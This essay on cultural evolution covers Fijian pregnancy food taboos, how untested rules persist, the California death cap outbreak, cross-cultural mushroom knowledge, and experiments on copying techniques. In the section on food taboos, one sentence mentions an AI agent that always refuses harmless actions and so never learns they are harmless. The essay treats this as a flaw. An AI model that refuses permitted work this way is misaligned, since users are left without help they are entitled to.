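A *needless prohibition* is a rule against something harmless, which survives because nobody tests it. The clearest example on Yasawa is freshwater eel, which does not carry the toxins but which 19 per cent of women avoided during pregnancy. Henrich and Henrich think that these women over-generalised from moray eels, which nearly everyone avoids. When 55 adults compared ten kinds of animal, they judged the two eels to be very similar. Women who avoided freshwater eel also agreed less with the majority about the rest of the checklist, at 87 per cent compared with 93 per cent for the other women. This fits the idea that they had received less clear instructions and guessed the rest.

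Octopus, which 37 per cent avoided, needs a different explanation, since it does not look like any of the poisonous fish. When Henrich and Henrich asked 140 adults what kind of animal it was, 44 per cent called it a fish and 39 per cent put it in a category for other animals. Henrich and Henrich suggest that people are suspicious of animals that are hard to classify, and that they adopt taboos on animal foods more readily than on plants because meat more often carries disease.

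The octopus taboo may not be needless, however. *Ciguatera Fish Poisoning in the Caribbean Sea and Atlantic Ocean* lists octopuses among the invertebrates that can cause ciguatera. This doesn't show that octopuses around Yasawa are dangerous, but it means we can't assume they are safe. In Kiribati, another Pacific nation, people also tell pregnant women not to eat octopus. A health official quoted in *Socio-Ecological Factors That Influence Infant and Young Child Nutrition in Kiribati* said that women there avoid this source of protein for fear that the baby will be bald. A useful rule can come with a false reason, so a false reason alone doesn't show that the rule is needless.

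### How one misfortune becomes a rule

The sociologist Ze Hong argues in *The cognitive origin and cultural evolution of taboos in human societies* (2024) that many taboos begin when people look back for the cause of a misfortune. In a shorter essay, *Cultural taboos arise from a basic feature of the human mind*, he imagines a woman who has a miscarriage. Her family remembers that she ate rabbit, which was unusual for her, and decides it may have been the cause. Others hear the story and avoid rabbit to be safe. Later generations learn that pregnant women don't eat rabbit, but not why.

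Hong found a possible example among the Lahu people of southwest China. One village forbids brewing alcohol at home, so people buy it from other villages. Most villagers could say only that this was their way of doing things. An elder finally told Hong that someone had once brewed alcohol at home and died of a severe illness soon afterwards. Hong could not confirm the story, which the elder or someone before him may have made up to explain the rule.

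If eating rabbit did not cause the miscarriages, they will continue after everyone stops eating it, and people will look for a new explanation each time, so prohibitions pile up. Suppose a village has two serious misfortunes a year in pregnancy or childbirth, and one in twenty leads to a lasting rule. After a century, pregnant women would have ten new rules to follow, even if none of them did any good.

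People do not always forget the reasons for their taboos. *Restricting diet for perceived health benefit* reports why women in rural Cambodia avoided certain foods around childbirth. The women cited the mother's health for 69 per cent of the foods, the baby's health for 21 per cent, and tradition for only 4 per cent. This is evidence against the idea that taboos usually end up as customs followed without a reason. But the women's reasons may not be the original ones, since people can come up with a plausible reason for a rule they already follow, as the women on Yasawa seem to have done.

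### Rules that nobody tests

When everyone follows a rule, no one sees what happens when it is broken, so people lose the evidence that would show whether it is useful or needless. Henrich and Henrich could not find enough women who broke the taboos to make a comparison, and the villagers have the same problem. If no pregnant woman eats freshwater eel, healthy babies will look like evidence that the taboo works, whether or not the eel is harmful.

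Occasional rule-breaking does little to show whether a food is harmful. If 5 per cent of pregnancies go badly whatever the mother eats, then on average one in every 20 women who break a taboo will have a misfortune that appears to confirm it. The other 19 show only that the food is not always harmful, which is also true of barracuda. To have a good chance of detecting that a food doubled the risk from 5 to 10 per cent, researchers would need to follow about 430 pregnancies in which the mother ate it and another 430 in which she did not. The 75 women in the Fijian study had 269 pregnancies in total.

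People may also look for confirmation of a taboo. In South Africa's Eastern Cape, *Food Taboos and Cultural Beliefs Influence Food Choice and Dietary Preferences* reports that some women blamed ringworm and weak immune systems in local children on mothers who had eaten fish, potatoes or peaches during pregnancy. These conditions are common enough that people can nearly always find a case to point to.

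It can be sensible not to test a rule even if it is probably wrong. *Never eat a Pigeon with a Pumpkin* (Sandberg and Fisher, 2024) discusses a poster that hangs in many kitchens in Myanmar and warns against combinations of food. Most of the combinations are harmless, but the poster claims that eating pigeon with pumpkin is deadly. Someone who thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that this is true would risk death by eating a dish they can easily do without. The paper also gives the example of avoiding all wild mushrooms, a practical rule for someone who can't tell which are poisonous.

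Fudenberg and Levine (2006) argue in *Superstition and Rational Learning* that, among people who learn rationally, a false belief is more likely to persist if testing it takes two or more departures from normal behaviour rather than one. Their example comes from the Code of Hammurabi, a set of Babylonian laws that used survival in the river to judge some accusations. If people behave well because they believe the river can identify the guilty, there are few accusations and so few chances to find out that it drowns people regardless of guilt.

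This theory suggests that a food taboo should be easier to overturn, because anyone can test it by eating the food. That would be true if the supposed harm were quick and certain, as with pigeon and pumpkin. But when the supposed harm is a rare one to a baby, a woman learns almost nothing from eating the food once. She would also risk her child's health, and probably a scolding, to spend a few more months eating something she could eat again after the birth anyway.

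Taboos sometimes disappear. In *Unravelling taboos and cultural beliefs associated with hidden hunger*, a study from Uganda, elderly women recalled that people used to forbid women to eat mudfish or chicken, but said women now eat both. Seeing others eat a food safely could help end a taboo, but Sandberg and Fisher cite the biochemist N. W. Pirie, who observed that taboos can last for centuries among people who know that others eat the food without harm.

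A needless food taboo does more harm when people have fewer other foods to eat. A woman with plenty of other fish loses little by avoiding freshwater eel. *Food taboo practices among pregnant women in Deder town, Eastern Ethiopia, 2024* reviews taboos in Asia and Africa on milk, eggs, fruit, nuts and vegetables. These taboos contribute to undernutrition in mothers and babies. In fishing households in Komodo, Indonesia, mothers withhold fish from small children because they think it causes allergies or stomach upsets. *Dietary diversity and fish consumption of mothers and their children* found that in the wet season, 32 per cent of mothers ate fish when their child did not. An AI agent that always refuses a harmless action likewise gets no evidence that the action is harmless, and its caution makes it less useful to its users.

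### Could a needless rule be useful?

A needless rule may help a group learn to enforce its useful ones. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), using simulated agents that learned by trial and error. The agents collected 24 kinds of berry, each worth 4 points. One kind was poisonous, but the poison took effect only 100 steps later, when it cut the value of every berry to 1 point. The delay made it very hard for an agent to learn which kind was poisonous.

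In one version, an agent that ate the poisonous berry appeared in a different colour to the others. They could then punish it, in which case the offender lost 35 points and the punisher gained 15. This taboo helped the agents because they learned not to eat the berry to avoid being punished, without having to discover that it was poisonous. In another version, the same happened to agents that ate one particular harmless berry. With both taboos in force, the agents learned to punish offenders and obey the rules faster and more reliably, apparently because they had more chances to practise.

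The extra taboo improved the agents' results only in the middle stages of learning. It also did them little harm, since they still had 22 other harmless kinds of berry. A village that forbade hungry women to eat eggs and milk would do far more harm. Köster and colleagues supplied the rules and made sure that one of them was correct, so the simulation shows how a group could learn to enforce a good rule but not how it would find one.

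### Spices and the habit of finding a use for every custom

Other customs may also protect people in ways they don't understand, though the close match between the Fijian taboos and the toxins doesn't establish this. Henrich and Henrich mention the use of spices in meat dishes as an example. In 1998, the biologists Jennifer Billing and Paul Sherman proposed that spices protect people from food poisoning. Many spices kill microbes, food spoils faster in the heat, and traditional recipes from hot countries contain more spices on average.

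In *There is little evidence that spicy food in hot countries is an adaptation*, Bromham, Skeels and colleagues (2021) tested the idea on 33,750 recipes from 70 cuisines. They confirmed that hotter countries use more spices. But neighbouring countries tend to have similar weather and similar food, and their cuisines often share an origin. If ten cuisines in a hot region descend from one spicy cuisine, they provide little more evidence than a single case. Once the researchers accounted for this, they found no sign that temperature itself made food spicier.

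They also compared spice use directly with rates of illness. Their summary, *Why do hot countries have spicy food?*, explains that cuisines with more spices come from places with more food poisoning, but also from places with more deaths in car accidents. Spices can't cause or prevent car crashes, so the pattern probably reflects poverty and other differences between countries. Contrary to two further predictions, recipes in places with more infection did not use more vinegar or alcohol, which also kill microbes, and the spiciness of meat dishes did not depend on the level of food poisoning. Spices might still prevent illness sometimes, but these results give little reason to think that this is why hot countries use them.

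CTV News' *Cannibalism is bad for your health, scientists find* also infers a taboo's origin from its effect. It describes a model by Michal Misiak and Petr Turecek in which long-term cannibalism spreads disease until the population collapses, and concludes that this harm is why cannibalism became taboo. The model can show that avoiding cannibalism is healthy, but people could have come to forbid it for other reasons.

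The evidence from Fiji is better than the evidence for spices because it compares foods within the same villages. Pregnant women there avoid barracuda but not surgeonfish, and neither the climate nor the villagers' wealth can explain that difference. But all three villages share a culture, so they are closer to one case than to three. In the 1930s, the anthropologist Laura Thompson recorded pregnancy taboos on turtles and moray eels at the other end of Fiji, under the same Fijian name for large fish. This suggests that the taboos are old and have a common origin. Studies of related communities whose reefs have little or no ciguatera would help. If pregnant women there avoid the same fish, the taboos may have lasted through inheritance alone.

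## Wild mushrooms and knowledge that fails in a new place

A fish taboo does little harm if people carry it to a reef without ciguatera. A belief about what is safe to eat is riskier to carry, because something poisonous in the new place may look like a familiar food. Some people who ate wild mushrooms in California between November 2025 and May 2026 mistook poisonous ones for a familiar kind. According to a health department warning in YubaNet's *El Niño Rains Could Trigger Another Poisonous Wild Mushroom Surge* (2026), the mushrooms put 50 people in hospital and killed four of them, in a state that usually has fewer than five such poisonings a year.

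### A poison that gives no early warning

The death cap (*Amanita phalloides*) came to North America from Europe, probably in contaminated soil. The western destroying angel (*Amanita ocreata*) is native to California. Both contain amatoxins, which stop cells from making proteins. *Ulcerating Ileocolitis in Severe Amatoxin Poisoning* explains that these poisons block an enzyme cells need to read their genes. They damage the liver most, partly because whatever the gut absorbs goes there first.

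Bitterness gives some warning about raw cassava, but death caps and destroying angels can taste like edible mushrooms, according to the California Department of Public Health's *Poisonous Wild Mushrooms*. A survivor may well develop an aversion to the taste, but edible mushrooms can share that taste. Boiling, freezing and drying don't remove the poison either, so people have to recognise these mushrooms and leave them alone.

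Japanese macaques may be able to tell dangerous mushrooms from safe ones. On the island of Yakushima they eat 67 species of mushroom, and sometimes sniff or nibble one before eating it. The primatologist Akiko Sawada reports in *Mushrooms as ‘food for thought’* (Papa, Bender and colleagues, 2023) that the macaques examine and reject *Amanita* mushrooms more often than any others. Sawada thinks they may share knowledge about mushrooms, but how they learn to tell the species apart is not yet known.

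Eating only a little of an unfamiliar mushroom, as rats do with a new food, gives limited protection. *Amanita Species Mushroom Poisonings* (Brandecker, Hayman and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient who ate half a mushroom. He recovered, but a liver enzyme in his blood reached 8,575 units per litre, when the normal upper limit is 63. The amount eaten still matters. A 45-year-old man died, while two relatives who ate less of the same mushrooms survived. Another man died after eating one large mushroom, but he already had kidney failure.

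The timing of the illness is also misleading.

| Time after the meal | What the victim notices | What is happening in the body |
|---|---|---|
| First six hours or so | Usually nothing | The gut absorbs the poison and the liver takes it up |
| After that | Stomach pain, vomiting and diarrhoea | Blood tests may still show no liver damage |
| 12 to 36 hours | Symptoms may fade | Tests show damage to the liver and kidneys |
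| 2 to 6 days | Severe illness in the worst cases | The liver and kidneys may fail |

The apparent recovery can fool doctors as well as patients. One 29-year-old man had eaten 20 mushrooms. An emergency department diagnosed an ordinary stomach infection and sent him home. He came back the next day and died four days later.

The delay also prevents a family from learning from whoever tastes the food first. At a shared meal, everyone has eaten long before anyone feels ill. At least 15 of the first 39 patients in the Californian outbreak fell ill along with relatives, including six members of one family. A family using a taster would have to wait several days before the others ate, because the taster might seem to be getting better on the second day.

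### The outbreak in California

The first two patients were a brother and sister who ate mushrooms that a relative had picked. They went to hospital four days after their symptoms began, and on 18 November 2025 their doctors called the state's poison control service. By 17 March 2026 the service knew of 39 cases. Four of these patients died, three needed a liver transplant, and the other 32 recovered. This 10 per cent death rate is at the low end of the 10 to 20 per cent range that Brandecker and colleagues give for patients who receive modern care. Among 205 cases reported in Europe between 1971 and 1980, the death rate was 22 per cent overall and 51 per cent among children under ten.

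Cases continued after the usual season. The California Department of Public Health (2026) counted 12 more from mid-April on and noted that the outbreak had reached counties where these mushrooms had been uncommon. By 19 May the total was 50, with at least four transplants but no further deaths. The state's previous major outbreak, in 2016, had 14 cases.

Early rain and a warm autumn had produced an enormous crop of death caps. Local mushroom enthusiasts are often the first to notice such a bloom. In 2016, members of the Bay Area Mycological Society alerted poison control to one (Vo, Montgomery and colleagues, 2017, *Amanita phalloides Mushroom Poisonings*). In late November 2026, the state warned that El Niño rains could bring another surge.

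### Did people mistake death caps for mushrooms from home?

Brandecker and colleagues write that many of the patients had gathered similar-looking mushrooms in other countries, although nobody has published a count. One 49-year-old man died after eating mushrooms like those he had eaten in Mexico. The patients spoke at least six languages besides English, including Mixteco, from Mexico, and Mam, a Mayan language spoken mainly in Guatemala.

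El Tímpano (2026), a news organisation for immigrants in the San Francisco Bay Area, interviewed a Mam speaker whom it calls M.G. On 23 December 2025, she saw white mushrooms in a park in the Oakland hills. They looked like the *piosh* that people gather and eat in the Guatemalan highlands, so she took one home and cooked it. She, her husband and their teenage son ate the dish. Her toddler spat out a bite, though toddlers often spit out harmless food. About eight hours later, the other three began to feel ill. Her husband, who had an undiagnosed liver condition, needed a transplant.

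Other patients had different reasons. A homeless woman ate mushrooms she found in a bag on top of a rubbish bin, and one patient reported eating mushrooms because they lacked food. *Medical error in treatment of Amanita phalloides poisoning in pre-hospital care* (Smędra, Wochna and colleagues, 2022) reports that hardship has led to similar poisonings among refugees in Europe.

Most of the Californian patients who stated a preferred language chose Spanish, but this alone doesn't show that they confused two species. Many Californians speak Spanish, and some groups may pick more wild mushrooms than others. If one group gathers ten times as many as another, it will have about ten times as many poisonings even if both are equally good at telling mushrooms apart. Patients' own statements about the resemblance are stronger evidence.

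The bloom is the obvious reason cases rose more than tenfold in one season. It put far more death caps in front of people who had never had to tell them from edible mushrooms. The resemblance alone can't explain the rise, since people from Mexico and Guatemala were also living in California in earlier years.

People who have never moved also make this mistake. *Amanita Section Phalloideae Species in the Mediterranean Basin* reports that in Spain, spring poisonings by the death cap and its relatives are about ten times as common in regions where people gather similar edible species then. Some of the difference may arise because more people there pick mushrooms in spring.

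### Why a good rule stops working

Suppose a woman in Guatemala gathers white mushrooms by a rule her mother taught her, and eats 500 meals of them without harm. If even 1 meal in 100 had been poisonous, her chance of getting through all 500 unharmed would have been under 1 per cent (0.99^500), so she has excellent reason to trust the rule there. Now suppose she moves near Oakland, where a fifth of the mushrooms that fit the rule are death caps. If she ate one mushroom at each of ten meals, her chance of avoiding death caps would be about 11 per cent (0.8^10). The rule could put her in more danger than a beginner, who might leave the mushrooms alone.

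Her mother's rule didn't need to include a way to tell a *piosh* from a death cap if no death caps grew nearby. Focal News' *California Death Cap 'Super Bloom' Sickens 24, Kills One* describes a similar problem with Caesar's mushrooms, a group of edible *Amanita* species that death caps closely resemble. *Variation in traditional knowledge of culturally important macromycete species* places Caesar's mushrooms among the most important wild mushrooms in three Indigenous communities in Oaxaca. Debbie Viess, co-founder of the Bay Area Mycological Society, points out in the Focal News article that expertise gained in Mexico can fail in California, where other species grow.

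People who gather wild mushrooms may know a great deal about poisonous ones. In Jalisco, in western Mexico, children learn by going out with adults, who show them which features to check. According to *Traditional knowledge, uses, and perceptions of mushrooms among the Wixaritari and mestizos*, they may touch the poisonous kinds but leave them where they are. *Breaking the paradigms of residual categories and neglectable importance of non-used resources* documents traditional knowledge of more than 100 kinds of mushroom that people don't eat, while other studies usually list 17 or fewer. Even such extensive knowledge covers only the dangers that people have encountered.

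An experiment with a fishing task suggests why parents don't prepare their children for other places. In *Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning*, each generation of participants left messages for the next. When conditions stayed the same, the messages were mostly about which bait to use. When conditions changed between generations, more of them were about which fish to aim for, which remained useful even if the old bait no longer worked. Yet many participants in these changing conditions still recommended a bait, perhaps because it had worked throughout their own turn. Someone who has always picked mushrooms in the same hills similarly has no experience from which to learn which parts of their knowledge apply only there.

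### Should people stop foraging?

On 5 December 2025, with 21 poisoning cases known, the California Department of Public Health (2025) advised people "not to forage for wild mushrooms at all during this high-risk season". Earlier advice was milder. Focal News reports that officials told people to "use caution" in 2016. In 2012, after soup made from garden mushrooms killed four people at a home for the elderly, officials told people to "be careful".

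Several mushroom experts told KQED, a public broadcaster, that the new warning was narrow and based on fear, and Viess wanted the state to direct people to places where they could learn. Professional foragers interviewed for Gazetteer SF's *If you’re not educated enough, there’s real danger* also complained that the state had left out education. UC ANR, the agricultural extension service of the University of California, compares foraging to hunting or operating farm machinery, which people can do safely with knowledge and practice. Some enthusiasts feared that a blanket warning would make people afraid of all fungi and discourage them from learning about any.

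The two sides disagree less about who should eat wild mushrooms. *MUSHROOMS GROW ALONG WITH ALARM* (2026) summarises the advice of mycologists around the state that people should not eat wild mushrooms unless they know the local environment, can consult an expert or belong to a mushroom club. By that standard, M.G. should not have taken mushrooms from the park either.

The state's best argument is that experienced pickers also make mistakes. Viess showed El Tímpano's reporter an edible mushroom with a cap very similar in colour to those of some destroying angels. A rule against picking any wild mushrooms takes no skill to follow and is short enough to print on a poster. But it doesn't help people who will pick mushrooms anyway, and someone with decades of experience in another country may assume that it is meant for beginners.

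The case numbers don't settle the argument. Of the 50 cases, 29 came to light after the December warning, but the bloom was continuing and there might have been many more cases without the warning. Nobody seems to have measured whether the warning put people off learning. Some of those at risk may never have heard it. M.G. picked her mushroom 18 days after the warning, and three weeks later the state released a set of fact sheets and videos in several languages.

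Another approach is to tell experienced foragers where their knowledge fails. Alameda County held an online class for Spanish and Mam speakers, where a naturalist explained how to identify the toxic species. Molly Chung, who manages a programme at the county's health department, said the county wanted these foragers to know that California has mushrooms that don't exist in their home countries, and didn't want to take foraging away from people for whom it is part of their culture.

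Crecencio Ramirez, who broadcasts in Mam on a community radio station, did something similar after hearing M.G.'s story. He showed pictures of death caps beside edible species in a live video. Several viewers told him they had thrown away mushrooms from the Oakland hills that they had been about to cook. Only the viewers themselves identified these as death caps. Still, they heard the warning in their own language before they ate, and it covered the mistake they were about to make.

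The disagreement continued into the next season. *Death caps in Mendocino County turn up in Ukiah neighborhoods, sightings show* (Coryell, November 2026) reported that poison control was telling people not to pick wild mushrooms, while a local mushroom club was telling them to learn the species first.

### Alaska and Chukotka

People on the two sides of the Bering Strait have similar land, similar food and old family ties, but in the early 2000s they held opposite beliefs about mushrooms. In Alaska, most people who had an opinion considered all the local mushrooms poisonous, and others didn't think of them as food. Elders said the Inupiaq word for a mushroom means something that makes your hand come off. In Chukotka, on the Russian side, people gathered buckets of mushrooms in late summer and fried, dried and pickled them for the winter. They said every local kind was edible. Their favorites,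 boletes and milk caps, are plentiful on both sides.

The people of Chukotka had avoided mushrooms too until about the 1960s. The Yupik there called them devil's ears, and anyone who touched one by accident had to blow on their fingers. The Chukchi, many of whom herd reindeer, thought of them as reindeer food. Then Soviet policy brought in more settlers from western Russia, where people love picking mushrooms. Teachers took children out to gather them. One Yupik woman remembered that after one outing, her mother and grandmother woke her again and again during the night to make sure she wasn't ill. At first parents refused to have the mushrooms in the house, so the teachers had the children take them to the school canteen. Adults accepted mushrooms later, often after Russian colleagues or friends had taught them mushroom picking or served mushrooms at a feast.

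The prohibition ended because outsiders trusted what they had learned elsewhere. Like M.G., the Russians saw familiar-looking mushrooms in a new place and ate them. They were right to, because many of the mushrooms in Russian forests also grow on the tundra. The safety of relying on such knowledge in a new place depends on which species grow there, and a newcomer can't learn that from how well the knowledge worked at home.

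Alaskans who avoid mushrooms give up a tasty food, but it has few calories and they have plenty of fish and meat. Their rule is mostly unnecessary at home, but it would protect them if they moved to California. The Chukotkan belief that every mushroom is edible gives people more to eat, but someone who acted on it in Oakland could easily die.

### How mushroom knowledge grows and decays

Bender and Oterhals (2025), in *Is This Edible Anyway?*, regard mushroom knowledge as a prime example of cumulative culture. Over generations, people gather reliable information about which species are edible and how to tell them apart. But Bender and Oterhals argue that this process also shapes people's attitudes to mushrooms and what they count as edible, and that knowledge can decline or disappear as a result.

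In a Norwegian laboratory experiment, *Cultural Transmission and Evolution of Mushroom Knowledge*, a trained assistant described 24 mushrooms to the first participant in each of seven chains. The assistant called each mushroom poisonous, edible or inedible and added a fact about death, survival or something neutral. Participants passed the information on through eight generations. The added facts gradually disappeared until little remained except whether each mushroom was edible, and participants strongly tended to call mushrooms poisonous. Whether the source was familiar or unfamiliar made no significant difference.

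Most of these participants were already wary of mushrooms before the experiment, so a less wary group, such as Russians, might make different mistakes. The loss of detail may be more general, since *Norms emerge through iterated learning* also found that explanations were lost over generations, leaving only the rules.

Wrongly calling a mushroom poisonous is a fairly safe mistake for each person, but it harms the community later. Once everyone avoids all mushrooms, nobody needs to know which ones are deadly, and there may be no expert left to ask in a hungry year.

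Knowledge can also fade where people still eat mushrooms. Adults in Jalisco complained that the young were less interested, and researchers there blame economic change, the growth of towns and formal schooling. In Tshopo province, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, *Uses and importance of wild fungi* found that younger people knew only the common edible species and a few that they used for making toys. Some of them may learn more as they get older. Several earlier studies found that people lose some of their mushroom knowledge when they move to a new area, but the Ngando, who had moved to Tshopo from another province, still knew a great deal.

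Two centuries ago, country people in Scandinavia paid little attention to mushrooms as food. Interest has since grown, and *How funnel chanterelle (Craterellus tubaeformis) became an urban forager favorite in Scandinavia* credits the change mostly to fungi experts and public authorities, joined more recently by cooks and people on the internet. Mushroom pickers can start with a few simple rules. In neighbouring Finland, the cognitive scientist Roope Kaaronen found that foragers use precautionary rules of thumb alongside more complex ways of deciding what to pick.

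Books can spread this knowledge faster than parents can, but they also preserve mistakes. *Mushroom hunting and consumption in twenty-first century post-industrial Sweden* warns that an old field guide can be hazardous, because experts have since reclassified at least one species from edible to dangerous. Some Swedes still pick poisonous mushrooms because their handbook recommends them.

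## Experiments on copying a technique without understanding it

A mushroom gatherer can follow a handbook without knowing why one species is safe and another is not. People often process cassava and keep taboos in much the same way. Researchers disagree about whether this kind of knowledge can improve among people who don't understand it. They have tested this mostly with harmless tasks, such as making a wheel roll faster.

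### Two views of how techniques improve

Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich, who study how culture evolves, argue that a technique can improve even if its users don't understand it, as long as they keep small improvements by copying whoever gets the best results. Henrich's account of cassava is an example.

The psychologist François Osiurak and his colleagues argue that people improve tools through *technical reasoning*, or reasoning about how physical things work. In their view, a learner who watches someone make a tool works out what the steps are for and reconstructs the technique. *Bringing cumulative technological culture beyond copying versus reasoning* (Osiurak, Claidière and Federico, 2023) describes the opposing view as the dominant one, in which people can faithfully reproduce what others do with tools without understanding it. Olivier Morin, who with Hugo Mercier disputed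 Henrich's account of cassava, has studied how traditions survive. *Culture without copying or selection* cites his work on children's games, some of which have stayed the same for remarkably long periods although the players soon grow up. The paper suggests that a tradition can remain stable because people tend to change it in similar ways.

Heyes, in *The cognitive reality of causal understanding*, calls the two camps the California and Paris schools, but they are closer than these names suggest. Derex and Boyd, in *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far*, claim that a technique can get better without its users understanding it better, but they deny ever saying that reasoning plays no role. They add that someone who could work out alone how to build an Inuit kayak would still need warm clothes, harpoons and other tools, and wouldn't have time to work out all of them.

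### Faster wheels, but no better understanding

In 2019 Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi published an experiment with 70 French students. Each student had five tries at making a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, giving 20,736 possible arrangements. The students worked in 14 chains of five. Everyone after the first student in a chain saw the previous student's last two arrangements and the speeds they produced. Students earned money for their own results and for those of the next person in the chain.

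Two things determine how fast the wheel goes. It spins more easily when the weights are close to the axle, and it starts better when there is more weight at the top and on the downhill side. The fastest wheel is a compromise between the two.

On their last try, the first students in the chains averaged 124 metres per hour. The fifth students averaged 146, and the fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154. After their five tries, the students guessed which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs. The first students averaged 4.6 out of 10 and the fifth students 4.5, so the students' understanding had not improved along with the wheels. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* (Derex, Edmiston and colleagues, 2024), a later review, concludes from such experiments that a technique can improve as long as people selectively copy successful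 solutions.

In another 14 chains, each student could also write down a theory of what made the wheel fast and pass it on. This made little difference to the wheels' speed. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only 6 received one that covered both factors, while 32 received one that covered a single factor and 18 received one that covered neither. Students who inherited a theory about one factor learned more about that factor and less about the other, probably because they mostly tried wheels that fitted the theory.

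A false theory can survive in the same way. *Social learning preserves both useful and useless theories by canalizing learners' exploration* (Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which some people received a misleading theory, for example that the wheel goes faster when the vertical weights are further out than the horizontal ones. Everyone then had five tries and saw the wheel's exact speed after each. Afterwards, 30 per cent of the people given the misleading theory still put it forward, while nobody in a group of 40 given no theory came up with it. People with a theory tried as many different arrangements as people without one, but they concentrated on arrangements that fitted it, so good feedback did not reliably correct the mistake.

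### Reruns and doubts about the test

Osiurak's group suspected that the 2019 test was a poor measure of understanding. For each pair of wheels, the students could also answer that there was no difference, which was always wrong. Guessing evenly among the three answers would score about 3.3 out of 10, compared with 5 if there were only two. Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues (2021), in *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*, repeated part of the experiment and found that understanding improved along with the wheels. According to a team member's account, *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, they rebuilt the wheel, removed the "no difference" answer and wrote longer tests.

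The extra answer doesn't fully explain the earlier result, since it was available to everyone in the chain and should have lowered the first students' scores too. But it added guesswork, which could have hidden a small improvement. *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* reports a further experiment from the same research programme, in which people received only partial or degraded information from the person before them. Their wheels and their understanding still improved, and their solutions became more alike. If people had only been copying, gaps in the information should have made these changes harder.

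Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, ran the task again with 90 people in Gothenburg. The wheels got faster, but a person's score on the knowledge test was unrelated to the speed of their wheel. The researchers also rated the written theories from 0 to 4. The ratings rose by about 0.4 per generation over the first four generations, and people with higher-rated theories built faster wheels. The researchers concluded that the test measured the wrong skill. Participants had practised building wheels, but in the test they had to compare pictures of wheels.

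The better theories are not clear evidence of better understanding either. Everyone after the first person had read the previous person's theory, so some of the improvement could have come from copying and polishing the text. Högberg and colleagues also doubt that the experiment reveals much about how early humans developed technology. Participants moved the weights through a computer, and some did not notice at first that there was a real wheel in front of them. Nearly all were students, who had presumably learned some physics at school. Heyes notes that children in Vanuatu copy the unnecessary steps of a procedure more faithfully than children in the United States do, which is another reason for caution about generalising from such groups.

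Brain scans give only indirect support to the Paris view. Bluet, Reynaud and colleagues (2025), in *The technical-reasoning network is recruited when people observe others make or teach*, showed people videos of tools being made. Brain regions that the researchers link to technical reasoning became more active when someone demonstrated how to make a tool, and to some extent when someone simply made one. But these regions did not become more active when viewers saw only the tool at different stages and had to work out the method themselves, although that should require reasoning. The researchers suspect that the videos were too short for viewers to work it out. The scans also can't show whether viewers understood the tool any better afterward.

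### Improvement when there is nothing to understand

All these experiments measured how much people understood, but none of them could show what would have happened without any reasoning. Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex, in *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution*, found a way to test this. They put 450 people into chains of five and gave them one of three tasks:

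- Some people adjusted the weights on a digital wheel and watched it roll.
- Some moved four sliders that followed the same rules as the weights, but did not know that the task had anything to do with a wheel.
- Some moved four sliders with randomly assigned payoffs, so there was no pattern to discover.

Payoffs improved along the chains in all three tasks, even the random one. A chain can improve even when people choose at random, because it gets more tries than one person does. Suppose one arrangement in ten is good. One person with five tries has a 41 per cent chance of finding a good one (1 − 0.9⁵), but a chain of five people, with 25 tries in total, has a 93 per cent chance (1 − 0.9²⁵). The chain benefits as long as people notice a good result and repeat it often enough to pass it on.

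People did better when there was a pattern. Part of their advantage was luck, since they tended to start with symmetrical arrangements, which happened to work well on the wheel. Saral and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with another 450 people, in which one weight was heavier and the aim was to make the wheel roll as slowly as possible. Symmetrical arrangements no longer gave a head start, but people still did better with a pattern. This advantage seemed to come mainly from the first three generations.

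People who could see the wheel did no better than people who moved abstract sliders. Heyes had asked whether the technical reasoning in the Paris school's account is a special way of thinking or just ordinary reasoning about physical things. If it were a special ability that helped people improve tools, seeing the wheel should have helped. The experiments support a compromise between the two schools, in which selective copying is enough for some improvement and reasoning speeds it up.

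### What Hadza bowmakers know

People who depend on a technique for their food might understand it better than students who have just encountered a wheel. In a study reported in ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021), Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood asked skilled bowmakers among the Hadza, a people in Tanzania who hunt with bows, about the trade-offs in designing a bow. They compared the answers with engineering research. Saral and colleagues give the example that adjusting the bowstring to make the arrow fly faster might also make the bow vibrate more.

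The bowmakers understood some of the trade-offs but not others, and some of their choices seemed to follow custom. There was no sign that older bowmakers understood more than younger ones, or that some knew much more than the rest. Because the Hadza rely on their bows and get feedback from every shot, this is good evidence that people can make an excellent tool without fully understanding it.

But the interviews can't show what earlier bowmakers understood. One of them might have understood a trade-off, found a good compromise and passed on only the design. ASU News reported that the researchers planned to study how much bowmakers learn from experience, teaching and watching others.

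### When copying beats improving

People who can copy a good technique may have little reason to spend time improving it. Miu, Rendell and colleagues (2024) studied this problem with a computer tournament in *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution*. They offered €25,000 in prizes and received 51 entries, each a set of rules for how simulated agents should learn. A population of 100 agents could learn 100 different behaviours, most of which brought little reward. In each round, an agent made one of four moves.

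| Move | What the agent gets |
|---|---|
| Innovate | A random behaviour it doesn't yet know, in its basic form |
| Observe | A behaviour that another agent is using, including any improvements |
| Refine | An improvement to a behaviour it knows, with smaller gains each time |
| Exploit | The payoff from a behaviour it knows |

Agents earned a payoff only by exploiting, so they gave up a round's payoff whenever they learned or refined. They died at random, after 50 rounds on average, and those that had earned more were more likely to have offspring. Offspring usually followed their parent's entry, so a successful entry spread through the population.

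A simplified example shows why an agent might prefer to let others do the refining. Suppose each agent lives exactly 50 rounds. An agent that spends one round copying a behaviour worth 10 points a round and uses it for the other 49 earns 490. If it also spends five rounds refining the behaviour, and each refinement adds 5 points, it earns 35 points in each of the remaining 44 rounds, or 1,540 in total. But a newcomer that copies the refined behaviour earns 35 points in each of 49 rounds, or 1,715. Once the behaviour is worth 100 points a round and each refinement adds only 1, an agent that just copies it earns 4,900, while one that also refines it five times earns 4,620.

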